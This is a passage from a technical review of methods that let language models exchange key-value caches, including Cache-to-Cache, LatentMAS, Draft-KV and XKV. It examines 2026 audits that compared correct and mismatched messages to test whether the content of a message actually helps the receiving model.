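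A large pairing gain can also mislead. If the same receiver scored 42 with correct messages and 25 with mismatched ones, the pairing gain would be 17 points and the system gain only 2. The receiver would be reading the messages, but mostly to its cost when they are wrong. The two gains are related as follows:

P = G + (A_R − A_D)

The term in brackets is the harm a mismatched message does, so a large pairing gain is good evidence of useful communication only if the system gain is also large.

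### The September 2026 audit

Wu and colleagues tested the fuser the Cache-to-Cache team released for Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen3-0.6B. Within each benchmark, they shuffled the sender's caches so that every question got another question's cache. They did this just before the fuser and changed nothing else.

| Benchmark | No message | Correct message | Mismatched message | System gain | Pairing gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
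| MMLU-Redux | 30.63 | 42.92 | 43.39 | 12.29 | −0.47 |
| ARC-Easy | 59.51 | 72.47 | 72.56 | 12.96 | −0.09 |
| ARC-Challenge | 39.08 | 54.52 | 54.10 | 15.44 | 0.42 |
| OpenBookQA | 39.20 | 52.60 | 52.60 | 13.40 | 0.00 |
| C-Eval | 31.05 | 41.75 | 41.01 | 10.70 | 0.74 |

On its own, the receiver scored almost five points lower on MMLU-Redux and two lower on ARC-Challenge than in the original paper, which makes the system gains here somewhat larger. That baseline doesn't affect the pairing gains, which show that nearly all of the improvement for this pair of models did not depend on what the sender had computed about the question.

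To check whether this was specific to one released fuser, the team trained others with the published recipe and closely reproduced the original Cache-to-Cache scores. They computed 95 percent intervals for the pairing gain of four fusers on five benchmarks. Three of the fusers were stages of one training run for the same pair of models, and the fourth connected Llama-3.2-3B to Qwen2.5-0.5B. Thirteen of the 20 intervals included zero. The other seven excluded it, compared with about one expected if content had no effect.

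The clearest content effects came from the Llama fuser, with pairing gains of 1.07 points on MMLU-Redux, 2.28 on ARC-Easy and 2.80 on OpenBookQA. Of the other four intervals that excluded zero, three were slightly negative and one was slightly positive. The last stage of the Qwen run has the same pairing gains as the released fuser, to the hundredth of a point, on at least four benchmarks. Two separate training runs are unlikely to agree so closely, so the last-stage figures may belong to the released fuser.

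Some retrained fusers transmitted content but still lowered the receiver's score. With Qwen3-1.7B as sender, Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 63.5 percent on ARC-Easy with no messages, 57.4 percent with correct ones and 50.6 percent with mismatched ones. The pairing gain (correct minus mismatched) was 6.8 points, and the system gain (correct minus none) was −6.1. The receiver apparently benefited from the sender's information but lost more from having its cache altered.

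The audit also tested whether a better sender helps the receiver more. With Qwen2.5-0.5B as receiver, replacing a 0.6B sender with an 8B one raised the sender's own MMLU-Redux score by 29.85 points but the receiver's by only 3.54. Wu and colleagues conclude that most of a stronger sender's advantage never reaches the receiver. This is true of the fusers they trained, but the receiver did worse with those fusers than alone. It scored 37.5 percent alone, between 33.4 and 34.6 percent with the 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B senders, and about 37.0 percent with the 8B sender, based on the reported rise.

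The training data may explain this result. For the same 0.6B sender and 0.5B receiver, Fu and colleagues reported an increase from 38.4 to 43.5 percent on MMLU-Redux, but they had trained that fuser on MMLU questions. The audit followed the recipe that uses general text. Fu and colleagues also found that gains generally grew with the size of the sender, again with fusers trained on MMLU. Testing those fusers with mismatched messages would show whether the growth came from the larger senders' knowledge.

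### How a fuser can help without a message

The fuser's output F(c, s) depends on both the receiver's cache c and the sender's cache s, and training rewards any output that makes the right answer more likely. The fuser can therefore learn a correction that ignores s. Suppose a receiver could answer 55 of 100 questions correctly but gets 15 of those wrong because it is biased toward option A. A fixed change to its cache that removes this bias would raise its score from 40 to 55, whatever s contained. A fuser with hundreds of millions of parameters could also learn more complex corrections that vary with the question, using only c.

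Wu and colleagues tried to isolate such corrections by averaging the fuser's output over the sender's caches for five other questions. The averaged output kept 93 to 96 percent of the accuracy on three benchmarks. That figure overstates the fuser's own contribution because it includes questions the receiver could already answer alone. The averaged output kept 86 percent of the gain over the receiver alone on MMLU-Redux and ARC-Challenge, and 73 percent on OpenBookQA.

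Fu and colleagues considered this explanation in their original paper. They argue that the gains don't come only from extra trainable parameters, because the receiver did worse when they fine-tuned it without a sender. But when the receiver served as its own sender, it kept 85 to 90 percent of the gain on all four benchmarks. A copy adds no new knowledge, so at most one or two points can be due to the second model. They suggest that the copy helps the way extra reasoning steps do, which may be right, but that benefit doesn't require a different model.

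Cache-to-Cache also tested replacing the receiver's cache with the sender's converted cache instead of fusing the two. Average accuracy was 20.7 percent, compared with 44.9 percent for fusing without gates and the 25 percent expected from guessing. The sender had processed the whole question, but the receiver evidently couldn't recover it from the converted cache.

The benefit is also limited to weak receivers in Li and colleagues' tests, which used released fusers for three pairs of Qwen models. These are the percentages correct:

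| Sender → receiver | Benchmark | Receiver alone | Text | Cache-to-Cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B → 0.6B | OpenBookQA | 38.4 | 46.6 | 49.3 |
| 0.5B → 0.6B | ARC-Challenge | 36.8 | 42.1 | 51.8 |
| 1.5B → 1.7B | OpenBookQA | 66.0 | 70.5 | 65.5 |
| 1.5B → 1.7B | ARC-Challenge | 72.6 | 73.9 | 67.6 |
| 7B → 8B | OpenBookQA | 83.2 | 86.9 | 80.6 |
| 7B → 8B | ARC-Challenge | 89.6 | 91.6 | 89.0 |

Text helped every receiver, while Cache-to-Cache helped only the smallest. This fits the idea that the fuser mainly corrects weaknesses, such as poor answer format, that are less common in larger receivers.

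Li and colleagues also asked how many extra questions a perfect judge could get right by choosing between the receiver's own answer and its answer with the cache. Any input that changes answers will produce some correct ones by luck, so they compared Cache-to-Cache with two inputs that added no relevant information. One was the question with its options reordered, and the other was the question with an unrelated text message. Both were matched to Cache-to-Cache in how often they changed the answer. In the smallest pair, these inputs produced 69 to 75 percent as many extra correct answers as Cache-to-Cache, or 80 to 86 percent with a stricter match. In the two larger pairs, they produced about as many or more in all five comparisons, and clearly more in two.

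The remaining advantage in the smallest pair may not come from the sender's content. The comparison inputs didn't pass through the fuser, so they lacked any correction it had learned. When the audit sent mismatched caches through the fuser, almost all of the gain remained.

### LatentMAS: copies of one model relay their caches

LatentMAS has no trained module that could be the explanation. In *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025) connect copies of a single model with different instructions. In one arrangement, a planner, a critic and a refiner work on a question in turn, then a solver writes the answer.

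The first three copies write no text. At each of up to 80 steps, a copy uses a fixed matrix to convert its final hidden state directly into its next input, instead of choosing a token. It then passes its whole key-value cache to the next copy, which places that cache before its own. All copies have the same width and coordinates, so the next copy can use the cache without mapping it.

Zou and colleagues report that, across nine benchmarks, this chain was on average 2.8 percent more accurate than a chain exchanging text and about four times as fast. They also prove that receiving the cache is equivalent to processing the previous copy's output directly. The transfer therefore loses nothing, but the proof doesn't show whether the next copy benefits from what it receives.

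Zhang and Emu tested this in July 2026 with Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. They split the overall effect of a message into the effect that remains when the message is about another question and the extra effect of having the right one. The overall effect is the system gain, and the extra effect is the pairing gain. These are the results in percentage points:

| Benchmark | Model | Questions | Overall effect | Effect of a mismatched message | Pairing gain |
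|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 4B | 100 | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| GSM8K | 8B | 60 | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| MATH-500 | 4B | 60 | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| MATH-500 | 8B | 40 | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |
| ARC-Challenge | 4B | 80 | −0.63 | −2.97 | +2.34 |
| ARC-Challenge | 8B | 40 | 0.00 | −1.56 | +1.56 |

For the 4B model on GSM8K, receiving any cache lowered the score by about six points, and the relevant content raised it by about five. These effects nearly cancelled, leaving an overall effect of −1.00. On MATH-500, more than half of the 15-point gain remained when the cache came from a different problem.

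A cache about the wrong problem can't supply the answer, but it could make the solver write less. Zhang and Emu let the models reason at length but cut them off at 2,048 tokens and scored unfinished answers as zero. If any earlier cache made the solver finish sooner, it would raise the score on long competition problems. Wu and colleagues discarded one of their LatentMAS runs because the same limit had affected its answers. Comparing how many answers were cut off in each condition would test this explanation.

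### A message from the receiver itself

Even a real pairing gain doesn't show that a second agent is useful, because the receiver might have produced an equally good message alone. Zhang and Emu therefore had the receiver generate its own message about the question, using the same method and amount of computation. If its own message works as well as the sender's, the benefit comes from extra computation on the question.

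On GSM8K with the 4B model, the receiver scored two points lower with the sender's message than with its own, and the interval included zero. The relevant content helped, but there is no sign that it had to come from another agent. On MATH-500, the receiver scored higher with the sender's message, by 6.67 points with the 4B model (the interval again included zero) and by 10 points with the 8B model (interval 2.5 to 20).

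The 8B result is hard to trust. The overall effect was also 10 points, so the receiver's own message about the right problem left its score unchanged, while messages about the wrong problems raised it by eight points. In LatentMAS, the sender differs from the receiver only in its instructions, so those instructions might have mattered more than the problem the sender worked on. The result could also be noise, since 10 points is only four of the 40 problems.

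All the MATH-500 results come from a single run per question. With 60 problems, the 15-point gain is nine problems, and the interval for the 6.67-point pairing gain runs from 0.42 to 12.50. These figures show how a gain can be divided, but they are too imprecise to establish how much of LatentMAS's gain usually comes from content.

### The August 2026 audit

Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, ran a larger test of LatentMAS, with 500 questions and five runs on each standard benchmark. They also tested it on facts that only the sender had. The sender read four made-up statements, each pairing two nonsense words, and the receiver had to say which of four words went with a given word.

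With Qwen3-8B, the receiver answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. When the sender had read irrelevant statements, the receiver scored 23 to 25 percent, which is about chance. With another question's cache, the score fell to about 11 percent, because the receiver usually gave the answer that fitted the statements behind that cache. Four other models from three families also scored close to 100 percent with the right cache, except Mistral-Nemo-12B, which scored about 85 percent. The cache can therefore carry specific facts that the receiver can read.

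On standard benchmarks, where the receiver could read the question itself, the right cache had almost no advantage over the wrong one. Qwen3-8B scored 93.7 percent on GSM8K with either cache. On ARC-Challenge it scored 96.6 percent with the right cache and 97.0 with the wrong one. Scores this high leave little room for a message to help, so the medical questions in MedQA are a better test. There the model scored 75.2 percent with the right cache and 74.8 with the wrong one. Setting the cache to zero lowered the score by 14.7 points, so someone who used only that control would have concluded that the cache's content mattered a lot.

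Before looking at the results, Cheng and colleagues used LatentMAS's reported advantage over text to set 2.8 points as the largest difference they would count as negligible. All seven combinations of Qwen3 model and benchmark met this criterion. The two Mistral-Nemo combinations did not, but they also showed no advantage for the right cache. The intervals reflect only variation between runs on the same 500 questions, so they would be wider for new questions.

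The three audits all tested LatentMAS with Qwen3-4B, which allows a direct comparison of the pairing gains, in percentage points:

| Audit | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Emu, July | 5.17 | 2.34 |
| Cheng and colleagues, August | 1.52 | 0.20 |
| Wu and colleagues, September | Between 0 and 0.60 | 0.60 |

All the estimates are positive, and the largest come from the smallest samples. The August audit found a clear but small advantage of about 1.5 points for the right cache on GSM8K. Its estimate is the best guide to the size of the effect because it used the most questions and runs.

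The audits' results differ more on whether LatentMAS helps at all. On ARC-Challenge with the same 4B model, the September audit found a system gain of 4.86 points, while the July audit found a loss of 0.63 points. The two audits used different questions and sampling settings, which may account for the difference. The August audit can't resolve this because it compared the right cache with altered caches but not with no cache.

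Cheng and colleagues also gave the private-facts test to two other methods. Cache-to-Cache, with Qwen2.5-7B as sender and Qwen3-8B as receiver, scored about 23 percent whether the receiver got the right cache or the wrong one, while a receiver that saw the statements as text scored nearly 100 percent. The test is harsh for Cache-to-Cache because the method was designed to fuse two readings of the same text token by token, and its training never required it to convey something the receiver hadn't read.

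KVComm, the KTH method that did well on the Countries game, scored 31 to 33 percent with the right cache and 22 to 23 percent with the wrong one. It may have conveyed so little information because it passed only 11 of 36 layers in this test, compared with 70 percent of layers in the earlier results.

### The best evidence that Cache-to-Cache transmits content

The original Cache-to-Cache paper appeared before the audits, but it includes a stronger fuser that they don't mention. This version first passes the sender's cache through an extra three-layer network and then combines it with the receiver's. Fu and colleagues tested it with Qwen3-4B as the sender and Qwen3-0.6B as the receiver:

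| Set-up | MMLU-Redux | ARC-Challenge | OpenBookQA | C-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver alone | 35.5 | 41.0 | 39.2 | 32.0 |
| Text from the sender | 43.0 | 52.0 | 46.4 | 37.0 |
| Standard fuser | 45.9 | 60.2 | 55.2 | 44.4 |
| Stronger fuser | 62.8 | 81.0 | 70.4 | 60.6 |
| Sender alone | 71.4 | 87.5 | 79.4 | 68.1 |

A learned correction to the receiver probably doesn't explain the rise from 41 to 81 percent on ARC-Challenge, since fine-tuning the whole receiver had brought it only to about 48. The stronger fuser probably passes on some of what the 4B model computes about the question. But the fuser also has more capacity of its own, and the paper doesn't report how it performs with the sender's cache for a different question. If accuracy stayed near 81 percent with the wrong cache, the gain would come from the fuser itself, and if it fell back toward 41, the gain would depend on what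 the 4B model had computed about the question.

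## Draft-KV: an 8-billion-parameter model informs a much smaller one

In the 2026 audits, a message about a different question usually helped the receiver as much as a message about the question it was answering. Wu and colleagues followed their audit with Draft-KV, a method designed to make the message's content matter. The sender first writes an answer to the question, and the receiver gets the sender's keys and values for that answer. With Qwen3-8B as the sender, Qwen2.5-0.5B answered 78.04 percent of MMLU-Redux questions correctly, compared with 37.45 percent alone and 36.40 percent with messages about other questions. The receiver is clearly using the content of the messages, but the 8B model had already written out its answers, and 75.04 percent of them were correct.

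### From a written draft to the receiver's residual stream

The sender writes a draft of up to 512 tokens that explains its reasoning and states its choice. It then processes the question and the draft together, and the system saves the keys and values at four layers. The receiver can look up only the keys and values of the draft's tokens.

A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it. The question's keys and values are therefore the same whatever answer follows, while the draft's also reflect the reasoning and answer written so far.

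Let k and v be the key and value of one draft token at one layer. Two linear maps convert them:

k′ = kW_K, v′ = vW_V

For the 8B sender and the 0.5B receiver, k has 1,024 entries and k′ has 128, so each map discards at least seven eighths of the directions in k's space. The eight matrices make up almost all of the interface's 1.05 million parameters, and both language models stay frozen.

At four of its own layers, the receiver searches the draft with its ordinary attention query q. Leaving out the division into attention heads, the weight on draft token j and the resulting mixture are:

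w_j = exp(q · k′_j / √d) / Σ_i exp(q · k′_i / √d)

z = Σ_j w_j v′_j

Here d is the number of entries in q. The mixture then becomes one more addition to the residual stream:

h_new = h + SelfAttention(norm(h)) + W_O(tanh(a) · z)

W_O is the receiver's own output matrix, and the learned number a sets how much gets through. It starts at zero, so an untrained interface leaves the receiver unchanged. The receiver attends to draft tokens by content rather than position, so the two tokenizers don't have to match. The receiver's current state affects what it takes from the draft, but the draft is fixed before the receiver starts, and the large model never reads the small one's activations.

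To test whether the draft matters, Wu and colleagues trained a version that sends the states of the question instead. With Qwen3-1.7B as the sender, these were the percentages correct on ARC-Challenge:

| What the receiver gets | Correct message | Mismatched message |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.10 | – |
| States of the question | 49.83 | 49.66 |
| States of the draft | 83.53 | 37.63 |

The question's states raised the score by almost ten points, but so did the states of an unrelated question. Cache-to-Cache has a different design but produced the same result.

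The question's states may still contain the answer. The first stage of training trains the interface on the states of written messages, which gives drafts an advantage. Cheng and colleagues also found that copies of one model could retrieve specific facts from a cache that contained no written answer. A safer conclusion is that writing the answer down puts it in a form that a small linear interface can convert.

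### Three stages of training

The first stage teaches the receiver to read the sender's states. The sender processes a message from a general collection of conversations, with a random key added to the end. The only text given to the receiver is an instruction to output the hidden message, and the interface learns to make the receiver reproduce the sender's text. Because the key is random, the receiver can't succeed by guessing what a typical message would contain.

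This stage gives the best evidence of how much information the interface can carry. With the 1.7B sender, the receiver's loss on new messages fell from 3.71 to about 0.60 per token, so the typical probability it assigned to the correct next token rose from about 2 percent to 55 percent. However, the test supplied the correct earlier tokens at each step.

In the second stage, the sender drafts a reply to a conversation and the receiver learns to produce the reference reply. The draft may be wrong, so the receiver has a reason to use it without simply copying it. Every fifth update repeats the first exercise so that the interface can still transmit text.

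The third stage uses 3,602 multiple-choice questions from the training and validation sets of ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge. It also limits the harm that a mismatched message can do. Let N be the average negative log-probability per token of the correct answer, which is lower when the receiver favors that answer. The training loss is:

N_correct + 0.1 · max(0, N_mismatched − N_none − 0.1)

The subscripts show which message the receiver gets. If N is 1.2 with no message and 1.7 with a mismatched one, the penalty is 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. If the mismatched message raises N only to 1.25, there is no penalty. Without this term, the receiver could learn to follow any message, even one about another question.

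Removing the penalty lowered accuracy on ARC-Challenge by 0.59 points with the correct message and by 1.71 points with a mismatched one. The pairing gain therefore rose from 45.90 to 47.02 points, even though the system had become less accurate. The first two stages mattered more, especially on MMLU-Redux, which was not used in the third stage's training. Accuracy there was 65.07 percent with all three stages, 55.40 percent without the second and 52.40 percent without the first.

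### Larger senders and new subjects

Wu and colleagues trained a separate interface of the same size for each of four Qwen3 senders, always with Qwen2.5-0.5B as the receiver. These are the percentages correct on MMLU-Redux, where the receiver alone scored 37.45:

| Sender | Average draft, tokens | Sender alone | Draft sent as text | Draft-KV | Draft-KV, mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 85 | 45.19 | 42.56 | 46.11 | 36.59 |
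| Qwen3-1.7B | 293 | 61.47 | 60.19 | 65.07 | 36.84 |
| Qwen3-4B | 264 | 73.79 | 71.15 | 75.98 | 25.80 |
| Qwen3-8B | 359 | 75.04 | 72.05 | 78.04 | 36.40 |

When the largest sender replaces the smallest in Draft-KV, the receiver's score rises about as much as the sender's own. With the Cache-to-Cache fusers in the same team's audit, the receiver's score rose only slightly. Longer drafts don't explain the rise with Draft-KV, because the 4B model wrote shorter drafts than the 1.7B model and helped the receiver more.

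The interface also worked on subjects outside its multiple-choice training. With the 8B sender, the receiver's score rose from 43.4 to 92.8 percent on OpenBookQA and from 41.8 to 74.8 percent on C-Eval, a Chinese exam. Draft-KV beat both the receiver alone and the mismatched message in all 35 combinations of seven model pairs and five multiple-choice benchmarks.

Every pair needed its own interface and about 25,000 training updates. *Think Before You Speak* avoids training by averaging the two models' caches, but the caches must have the same shape. With Qwen3-8B as sender and Qwen3-4B as receiver, an equal blend raised the receiver's MMLU-Redux score from 69.95 to 74.70 percent. For the same pair, Draft-KV raised it from 71.64 to 79.94 percent. With Qwen3-1.7B as sender and Qwen3-0.6B as receiver, the best blend raised the score by less than five points, and an equal blend lowered it from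 43.26 to 33.28 percent. Blending is much faster than Draft-KV because the sender doesn't write anything. Only a test that blends in the sender's cache from a different question could show whether the sender's content produced the gains.

### Sending the same draft as text

Draft-KV beat text in 33 of the 35 cases, by an average of 5.85 points. Wu and colleagues infer that the draft's states contain information that is missing from its text. The comparison can't establish this, because the interface was trained to make the receiver use drafts, but the receiver that read drafts as text had no such training.

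One example suggests that the problem was the receiver's reading. Asked how many diagonals a regular octagon has, the 1.7B sender works out the correct answer, 20, and names the right option in its draft. The receiver answers 8 on its own and still answers 8 after reading the draft as text. When given the draft's states, it chooses 20 with a probability of 99 percent.

A more capable receiver also gains less from using Draft-KV instead of text. With the 8B sender, Draft-KV's average lead over text on the five benchmarks was 8.1 points for the 0.5B receiver and 2.1 points for Qwen3-4B. A fairer test would train the small receiver to use written drafts, on the same questions and with a similar number of trainable parameters.

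### Whether the receiver adds anything to the sender's answer

In a multiple-choice test, the message needs to carry only two bits of information to pick one of four options. All 15 multiple-choice drafts printed in the paper end with the letter of an option, and the test then checks which letter the receiver assigns the highest probability.

The receiver may often just pick up that letter. In each of the paper's three examples of mismatched messages, it chose the letter that was correct for the question the message was about. For example, when it was asked to solve 14 = w + 23 but given a message about what kind of creature Chewbacca is, it chose C, the letter for "Wookiee".

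Copying can't fully explain the result with the 8B sender, because the receiver scored 36.40 percent with mismatched messages and would score only about 25 percent if it always copied an unrelated letter. With the 4B sender, it scored 25.80 percent, close to that level. Wu and colleagues argue that more than letters must get through, because averaging the interface's output over five other questions pushes accuracy below the receiver's own. But a mixture of unrelated letters could also override a correct answer. Cheng and colleagues measured how often answers followed the message in LatentMAS, where 64 percent fitted the mismatched message, compared with about 22 percent when the sender had read irrelevant statements. The same count for Draft-KV would show how often the receiver follows the letter.

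The receiver sometimes disagrees with the sender, and when it does, it corrects more answers than it spoils. With the 1.7B sender on MMLU-Redux, it correctly answered 299 of the 2,170 questions the sender got wrong, and missed 96 of the 3,462 the sender got right. In one ARC question, the grass is wet in the morning but the streets are dry. The sender's answer is rain. The receiver alone chooses the correct answer, condensation, with 99 percent confidence. After getting the sender's message, it still chooses condensation, but its confidence falls to 51 percent. When it reads the same draft as text, it switches to rain.

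Some of these corrections may result from the 512-token limit on drafts. The sender is scored on the answer in its draft, so a draft cut off before giving one presumably counts as wrong. The receiver always picks an option and will sometimes be right by chance. With the 8B sender, the receiver's lead over the sender was 3.0 points on MMLU-Redux and 5.0 on C-Eval, where drafts averaged more than 355 tokens. On the other three benchmarks, drafts averaged 252 to 285 tokens and the lead was less than a point. However, the sender scored 93 to 98 percent on those three, which left less room for improvement. A count of unfinished drafts is needed to tell whether the limit explains some of the corrections.

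Asking the 8B model directly, with enough tokens to finish its answer, probably works better than using it to help the 0.5B receiver. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) lists the 8B model's MMLU-Redux score as 79.5 percent without extended reasoning and 87.5 percent with it. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the Qwen3 evaluations allowed answers of up to 32,768 tokens. The prompts differ from those in the Draft-KV experiments, but both scores are above the 78.04 percent that the receiver reached with the 8B model's help.

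Draft-KV doesn't save time either. It took 12.02 seconds per question, compared with 11.91 for the 8B model alone, because writing the draft takes nearly all of that time. Draft-KV also used twice as much computation, since the 8B model processes the whole draft again to extract the states. When both models see the same question, there is little practical reason to pass the 8B model's answer through the smaller one.

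### When each model holds different evidence

The receiver has more to contribute when it knows something the sender doesn't. Wu and colleagues tested this by dividing the evidence for each question at random between the two models. They used HotpotQA and a similar benchmark, 2WikiMultihopQA, and counted only exact matches with the right answer. These are the percentages correct on HotpotQA:

| Sender → receiver | Receiver alone | Sender alone | Text | Draft-KV | Draft-KV, mismatched |
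|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B → Qwen2.5-0.5B | 32.28 | 11.93 | 13.20 | 21.91 | 14.47 |
| Qwen3-1.7B → Qwen2.5-0.5B | 32.28 | 21.18 | 22.68 | 35.04 | 12.37 |
| Qwen3-4B → Qwen2.5-0.5B | 32.28 | 29.04 | 28.57 | 40.34 | 14.76 |
| Qwen3-8B → Qwen2.5-0.5B | 32.28 | 35.21 | 34.59 | 42.48 | 15.05 |
| Qwen3-8B → Qwen3-4B | 42.71 | 35.21 | 41.72 | 45.12 | 37.88 |

With the 8B sender, the 0.5B receiver scored seven points higher than the better of the two models alone, a gain that repeating the sender's answers could not have produced. In one example, the question asks who created the show that featured parody advertisements for the "Happy Fun Ball". The sender's evidence names the show, *Saturday Night Live*, and the receiver's evidence says that Lorne Michaels created it. Alone, the sender guesses Lorne Balfe and the receiver gives the name of the show. With the sender's states, the receiver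 answers "Lorne Michaels". This example is one of four chosen from cases where Draft-KV succeeded and the sender failed, but the seven-point gain comes from the overall scores.

The gains are much smaller than on multiple-choice questions. Across the 14 combinations of models and benchmarks, the system gain averaged 2.5 points and the pairing gain averaged 13.5. Most of the pairing gain reflects harm from mismatched messages. In six of the 14 combinations, the receiver did worse even with the correct message than with no message. The sender in all six had 3 billion parameters or fewer.

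Draft-KV beat text in all 14 cases, but the text message was poorly suited to the task. The sender had to answer the question from half the evidence, and the 0.5B receiver seems mostly to have repeated that answer. With text, the receiver scored within 1.5 points of the sender on HotpotQA and within 3.1 points on 2WikiMultihopQA, for all four Qwen3 senders. Sending the evidence itself as text would be a stronger alternative. Giving one model all the evidence in its prompt would also show how much of the possible gain Draft-KV achieves.

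### Dual-cache communication

An independent team designed a method for this situation in August 2026. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models*, let the receiver's state influence what the message contains. (They are not the Liu team behind *Vision Wormhole*.) Their method, XKV, works without a written draft:

1. Each model reads the question and its own share of the evidence.
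2. A trained translator condenses each model's key-value cache into one to three summaries per layer and attention head.
3. It combines both models' summaries into a shared memory, with one vector for each of the receiver's layers.
4. Every position in the receiver's cache looks up this memory and gets its own change ΔC.

The receiver then answers from the cache C + ΔC. Both models stay frozen. The translator averages 4.55 million parameters and can connect models with different depths, cache shapes and tokenizers.

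The experiments used Qwen3-0.6B, Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B in all nine combinations of sender and receiver, including pairs of identical models. The comparison method LCF-X summarizes only the sender's cache, and Liu and colleagues adapted it to connect different models. Scores are averages over the nine pairs, using F1 for ROPES, MuSiQue and HotpotQA and accuracy for the other two:

| Benchmark | Text | LCF-X | XKV |
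|---|---|---|---|
| ROPES | 49.3 | 52.8 | 57.0 |
| MuSiQue | 16.9 | 18.5 | 19.6 |
| QASC | 76.9 | 73.4 | 76.7 |
| StrategyQA | 63.9 | 61.2 | 65.0 |
| HotpotQA | 37.2 | 43.0 | 43.6 |
| Average | 48.9 | 49.8 | 52.4 |
| Time per question, milliseconds | 1,140 | 228 | 168 |

XKV was almost seven times as fast as text, because the sender doesn't write anything. Letting the receiver influence the message helped only slightly. When the translator summarized only the sender's cache, the average score on three benchmarks fell by 0.46 points.

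These results are weaker evidence than Draft-KV's on whether the sender's content reached the receiver. Liu and colleagues don't report how the receiver scored without a message or with a mismatched one. They also trained their translator on answers, an advantage the receiver reading text did not have.

The choice of sender made little difference. With Llama as the receiver, the average score was 62.7 with Qwen as sender, 62.2 with Gemma and 62.0 with another copy of Llama. With Gemma as the receiver, the three averages were between 43.0 and 43.2. The three senders may pass on simple evidence equally well, or most of the gain may come from the translator.

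*kvloom*, a public reimplementation of XKV, provides the missing baseline. Over six pairs of models and the same five benchmarks, the receivers averaged 45.1 alone and 59.6 with the translator. These averages come from only 80 to 100 questions per combination of model pair and benchmark, and each translator was trained on the benchmark it was tested on. Much of the 14.5-point gain could therefore come from adaptation to the task. Testing the translator with a mismatched cache would show whether it does.

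*kvloom* also found that when the translator repeatedly modified a cache it had already changed, the score after five turns fell below a quarter of its first value in 29 of 30 combinations. Computing each change from the receiver's original cache kept the score constant in all 30. A live loop that repeatedly writes to another model therefore has to keep its earlier changes from building up, even if a single change works well.
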